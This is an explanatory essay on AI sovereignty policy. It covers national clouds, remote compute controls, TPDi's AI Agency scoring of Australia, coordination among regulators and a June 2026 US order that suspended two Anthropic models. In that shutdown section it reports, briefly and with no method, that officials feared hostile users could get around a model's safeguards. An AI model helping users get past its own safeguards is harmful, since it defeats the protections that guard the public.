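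Backing domestic providers would reduce a country's reliance on foreign ones, but national clouds have struggled to reach a competitive size. France started a "sovereign cloud" project in 2009 and closed it as a failure in 2020. Smaller European companies now try to make up for their size, some by pooling the capacity of several providers and others by specialising in customers such as defence and healthcare, according to a study of 19 AI cloud providers by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

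The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would give such companies a protected market. According to *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026), the act would set four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location. It would in effect keep non-European providers out of sensitive work while leaving most other work open to them. Huynh expects higher costs and a temporary loss of capability in the protected market. Limiting the restriction to sensitive work seems sensible because a foreign government's access to data would do the most harm there.

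Malaysia has instead spread its dependence across the United States and China. It now hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, and it has reaffirmed its neutrality under pressure from both countries. If one of them threatened to cut off access, Malaysia would still have the other. Huynh points out that this may expose data in the country to both American and Chinese law. The strategy also works only if customers can move their systems from one provider to the other in time. Fortune argues that for countries with very small digital economies, such as Cambodia and Laos, hedging matters far less than building skills and infrastructure.

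The remaining option is to use chips from other suppliers. ITPro reports that American and Chinese companies are investing in their own accelerators. If a third country replaced Nvidia's chips with Google's or Amazon's, it would spread the commercial risk but still rely on American suppliers. If it chose Huawei's, it would depend on China instead and, for now, use less advanced hardware. Some governments may accept that. Lacina Koné, who heads the African digital policy body Smart Africa, told the New York Times that African policymakers were talking to Huawei about converting existing data centres, and that "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs".

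### Renting compute abroad

A country arguably doesn't need AI compute on its territory, because its companies and universities can rent it over the internet. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), nearly every state other than the US and China gets its most advanced AI through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces. Few of these states could build a competitive alternative, and for many users a distant data centre is good enough.

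Renting compute from far away can be slow and expensive, and the customer may have to comply with another country's laws. Governments can also restrict remote access. US export controls limit chip sales, but Chinese companies have still been able to use the same chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close this gap by treating remote access to compute as an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that if the Commerce Department then issued rules, cloud providers would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. Opponents of such controls say that open access lets the US see what Chinese companies are doing and protects American providers' market share.

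The bill is aimed at China, but any country that relies on rented compute could face similar conditions. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that states may have to limit their cooperation with Chinese technology companies to keep their access. An Amazon data centre at home would not solve this, because Amazon would have to follow American rules there too. The rental objection is therefore fairly strong against governments that want local data centres only to be sure of access, but much weaker against those that want to regulate AI, since a government can't inspect a machine in another country.

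### Buying sovereignty from foreign companies

The large technology companies now sell products to meet the demand for sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that these products can give a country more control over its infrastructure and data, but often rearrange dependencies instead of removing them. CIO Dive's report on the survey adds that they could tie customers more closely to the supplier, and gives Nvidia's "AI factories", which are locally owned AI clouds, as a particular example.

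Such products differ in which of the three levels they change. A foreign provider that promises to keep European data in Europe addresses location, but it is still subject to its home country's law. The "sovereign" AI cloud that Nvidia is building with Deutsche Telekom goes further because it involves a German company as well as a German site, but the chips are still American. That may be a good arrangement for a government that mainly fears foreign access to its data, since it gains a lot from a domestic operator even if it can't choose its chip supplier.

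CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many governments now insist on full operational control of their clouds, and some on majority local ownership. Lehdonvirta is sceptical of more limited versions, which he calls "sovereignty-as-a-service". In Aalto University's *Cloud empires*, he asks what would happen to the data if the provider stopped supplying the extra protection, and whether intelligence services could then access it.

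## What does Hawkins propose for Australia?

Hawkins argues that Australia should ask how much power it has over each part of AI technology, rather than whether its AI is sovereign. She and her colleagues at TPDi call this power AI agency. In June 2026 they published a method for scoring it, along with scores for Australia. They advise Australia to build on strengths such as minerals and data, and to use them to bargain for what it can't make, such as advanced chips. The ANU centre had proposed better coordination of technology regulators before Hawkins worked there.

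### Coordinating the regulators

Several bodies regulate technology in Australia. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission deals with market power and consumer protection, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner with privacy, the Australian Communications and Media Authority with broadcasting and telecommunications, and the eSafety Commissioner with online harm. Many more bodies contribute to policy. The Australian Government's 2026 response to a Senate inquiry on AI listed at least 20 departments and agencies, from Defence to Safe Work Australia.

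Regulators' aims can conflict. For example, an age check that keeps children away from harmful material may require a platform to collect identity data that a privacy regulator would rather it did not hold. If the regulators don't talk to each other, they may give the platform incompatible instructions.

The ANU centre published two reports on the problem. For *Tending the tech-ecosystem*, published in May 2022 and sponsored by Microsoft, its researchers interviewed 32 senior people. According to a later summary in ANU Reporter, they found that poor coordination among politicians and policymakers was a key barrier to effective regulation. They proposed a model with seven bodies, including a Cabinet committee and a panel of independent experts, according to Brandon How's *Regulation*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the chart of the model "complicated".

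The centre revised the model for *Cultivating Coordination*, published in February 2023. A Senate report, in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 10*, lists three layers:

- In the Tech Policy Ministerial Coordination Meeting, ministers from different portfolios would discuss proposals before taking them to Cabinet.
- In the Tech Policy Council, senior officials would coordinate policymakers with each other and with regulators.
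- In the Tech Regulators Forum, the regulators would coordinate among themselves.

The last of these had a precedent in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which the four regulators above formed in March 2022. Weaver wrote in *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy* that the model would change nobody's mandate and would cost the government little. That makes it easy to accept, but with mandates unchanged, officials and regulators could not overrule each other, so the hard cases would still go to ministers.

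In early 2023 Weaver recommended the model to the Treasury, which was consulting on digital platforms. The Senate report recorded support from auDA, which administers Australia's .au domain names. Giggacher reported that the Prime Minister's department also agreed to work with the centre and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, on a guide to good policy design. The government seems to have only partly improved coordination. Every department now has a chief AI officer. But Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, reports that the technology industry was still complaining about a lack of coherence when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stepped in to set out the government's AI policy in July 2026.

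Hawkins should not get the credit for this model. ANU named Weaver as lead author of both reports, and a law school's record of the first also credits Walter G. Johnson. Hawkins was a student at Oxford when the second came out.

### Hawkins's own articles

Hawkins has written more under her own name about Australia's place in the world than about its regulators. In August 2025, she and Weaver called for Australia to lead in shaping the global order and the technologies that underpin it, writing in the journal *Australian Foreign Affairs*. In a February 2026 article for TPDi, she set out three priorities for middle powers over the following six months. The podcaster Stilgherrian (2026) lists both pieces in the notes to an interview with Hawkins and Weaver.

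Hawkins told Panichi (2025), in *New Australian tech-policy think-tank won't be 'anti-tech,' key official says*, that governments should regulate the big technology companies but that not all policy work has to end in legislation. This fits the ANU centre's approach of getting existing bodies to work together before creating new powers.

### How the AI Agency Tool works

TPDi published a draft of its AI Agency Tool in November 2025, took comments until mid-December, and released the final version in June 2026. Hawkins is the lead author, according to the release as printed in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. A library catalogue entry for the report lists only Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page, but that list is clearly incomplete, since another entry in the same catalogue also credits Rebecca Razavi.

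The term was already in use. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, had recommended agency as a buffer against political shocks six months before TPDi's draft. TPDi's main addition is a way to measure it. As Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) explains, an assessment has five steps:

1. Divide AI into 103 capabilities in six layers. The draft, which had 101, named the layers as infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance.
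2. Give each capability a maturity rating for how developed it is in the country.
3. Give it a sovereignty rating, based on four things: control over the capability at home, access to it through international partners, choice among alternatives if one fails, and leverage over others who need it.
4. Judge how scarce the capability is worldwide.
5. Combine maturity, sovereignty and scarcity into an agency score, which TPDi describes as a measure of national competitive advantage.

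The four parts of step 3 differ most from the usual debate, which is mostly about control. A country that imports all its AI chips has no control over making them, but it is better off with three suppliers than with one, and better still if the suppliers need something from it.

The location and ownership of AI data centres show what each part of the rating means. On maturity, TPDi's draft found that Australia had strong foundations in infrastructure, and the 2023 census put the country in the Compute North. Control is mixed, because Australian courts have authority over the buildings, but the largest cloud providers are American and must also obey American law. Access is good, since customers can rent machines both in Australia and abroad. Choice is weaker than the number of providers suggests, because one order from the US government could affect all the American ones. Australia has some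 leverage because foreign companies want to build there, so the government can attach conditions. On scarcity, many countries have data centres, but only 24 had public cloud chips fit for training AI at the end of 2024.

TPDi's overall judgement is favourable. The draft rated Australia's agency as high in areas linked to infrastructure but lower in making accelerators. The final report counts data centres among the country's strengths but identifies public-sector and public-interest compute as a critical gap. A country can therefore have plenty of data centres while its own agencies and researchers lack computing capacity.

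### Australia's scores and the National AI Plan

Australia has very high agency in eight capabilities, high agency in 58, low agency in two, and a level between high and low in the other 35. *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) lists the top eight as critical minerals, computer vision models, international influence, and medical, demographic, geospatial, infrastructure and environmental data.

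TPDi compared the scores with the Australian Government's *National AI Plan*, released in December 2025. It found that every significant commitment in the plan matched the evidence on where Australia should build, use or maintain an advantage. Those commitments include data centres, public cloud, the use of AI by government and small business, and international engagement. But the plan makes significant commitments on only two of the eight top capabilities, geospatial data and international influence. TPDi recommends more money or better coordination for the other six.

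The plan has little on making AI chips or building frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. TPDi doesn't consider this a failing because it thinks Australia has little competitive advantage in either. It wants the government to do more on regulatory oversight, inclusive and discerning use of AI, and models that reflect Australia's cultures. Oversight is an obvious concern because the plan's main change of course was to drop the mandatory guardrails the government had considered for high-risk AI. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) explain in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* that the government will instead rely on existing law and a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute.

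TPDi's praise for the plan warrants some caution because TPDi's early funders included the federal industry department, which published the plan, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the public cloud services that the assessment lists as a strength. The assessment's criticisms of the plan, especially on public-sector compute and oversight, suggest that the funders did not dictate the result.

### How far the scores rest on judgement

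The scores are mainly structured expert opinion. More than 250 experts contributed, and TPDi asked respondents to the draft whether it had rated any capability too high or too low. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but different experts could have produced different scores. The Australian Computer Society, which helped fund the work, summarised the draft in *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025) and said that several capabilities had limited or no available evidence.

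An assessor can look up mineral reserves or count data centres, but has no comparable figure for "international influence and norm-shaping". Hawkins and Weaver had called for Australian leadership in this area a year before their institute rated it very high. They may well be right, but the rating doesn't independently confirm their view.

The totals also depend on how finely TPDi divided the subject into capabilities. Five of the eight capabilities in which Australia has very high agency are kinds of data. If TPDi had counted them as one, the total would be four out of 99. The headline numbers are therefore much less informative than the scores for particular capabilities.

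Australia has high or very high agency in 66 of 103 capabilities, which is also odd given that TPDi describes its maturity as mostly "emerging". These can both be true, since maturity is only one of the three inputs. But competitive advantage is relative to other countries, and TPDi has so far published scores only for Australia, so readers cannot yet compare its 66 with a score for Canada or South Korea.

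A report from Brookings, an American think tank, and the Centre for European Policy Studies allows a partial check. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) used published data and country rankings to decide which countries lead in each layer of AI. They class Australia as a leader only in data assets, which agrees with TPDi's high ratings for data. They don't list it as a leader in physical inputs, the layer that covers minerals, and this matters because Hawkins wants to use minerals as a bargaining chip.

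### A test of dependence: the Anthropic shutdown

On 12 June 2026, within days of TPDi's report, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of the world's most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

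The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow weakness and thought the order was a misunderstanding. Australia's security agencies lost access to Mythos two weeks after getting it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

More data centres in Australia would not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality, not on where the machines were. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot point out in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (2026) that AI companies know roughly where their users are but not their citizenship. Anthropic could therefore comply only by shutting out everyone. American-owned cloud regions abroad have the same weakness.

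Fortune reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers who could switch to them quickly were therefore partly protected, losing some quality but not the whole service. Tanner and colleagues recommend preparing for this kind of event through "managed interdependence", which means mapping a country's dependencies layer by layer, deciding which ones it can realistically reduce, spreading purchases across suppliers and partners, and using technical standards and procurement rules to make switching easy. They conclude that almost no country could control the whole chain.

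Tanner and colleagues take an approach close to TPDi's, but TPDi divides AI more finely and puts more weight on leverage, while they rely more on alliances and on being able to switch. In June 2026 the ability to switch was probably more useful than leverage. Australia had signed a critical minerals agreement with the United States in October 2025, but the order still covered Australians. The US government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and both models were back for their respective users by 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, attributes this to talks between Anthropic and the government.

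Three days after the order, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, where Hawkins had started her career, published a direct criticism of TPDi's report in The Strategist, *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026). The article calls TPDi's idea of leverage largely abstract. It argues that leverage in practice means threatening to withhold minerals from a country that controls things Australia can't get elsewhere. It accepts that Australia's strengths are valuable but argues that they "do not compel reciprocity". It concludes that Australia should decide which capabilities it can't do without and build those at home.

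Hawkins said that Australia should use its leverage "just like the Prime Minister has leveraged Australia's gas reserves to secure diesel supply". But many countries sell diesel, while very few companies make advanced AI chips or frontier models. A seller with few competitors has less reason to make concessions, so the comparison is weakest for the capabilities where Australia most needs help. Australia could also use its leverage without making threats, by offering minerals in return for a written guarantee of access, agreed in advance. A government might still break the guarantee in an emergency, but doing so would at least have consequences.

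The shutdown supports the critics' point that a country can lose access suddenly. It is weaker evidence for building a frontier model at home, because it affected two models for less than three weeks. A longer ban, or one covering all American models, would make a much stronger case for doing so.

### Should Australia build its own AI?

Pressure for a domestic alternative grew after the shutdown. In October 2026 local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that Australia should build AI capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from local firms, bypassing free trade agreements if necessary (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). The companies would gain from such purchases, but their argument could still be right, because local suppliers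 need customers to survive and the government is a large customer.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who work at the Queensland University of Technology, make a more modest proposal. They want data stored in Australia under Australian law, data centres under Australian control, models that don't depend on a foreign provider, and the freedom for Australia to set its own rules. Australia could start from open models, which anyone can download and adapt, rather than build new ones. The researchers' example is Apertus, which Switzerland released in September 2025. Once an Australian operator runs a copy on its own machines, no foreign company can switch it off remotely. At a minimum, the researchers want no single government to be able to cut Australians off.

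TPDi could accept that goal, since it nearly matches what the tool calls choice. The disagreement is mostly about money and priorities. TPDi sees little advantage for Australia in building frontier models, while those who testified in October want domestic AI to come first. An open model on Australian machines looks like a reasonable compromise for most public services, but less so for cyber defence, where the security agencies had wanted Mythos because it could find flaws that other tools had missed.

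The government has meanwhile pursued American investment. Australia's cyber security chief pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in the country, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Training models there would bring in more AI compute, but the models would belong to American companies, and an order like the one in June could still cut Australians off from them.

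In November 2026 a parliamentary committee supported data centres and frontier training in Australia, but recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use and placing conditions on companies that train advanced models there, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Reserved capacity could help fill the gap in public-interest compute that TPDi had found. The conditions on training would be an example of the territorial regulation that Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu described in 2024. Because developers can train elsewhere, Australia can demand only what they will accept in exchange for its land, energy and political stability.
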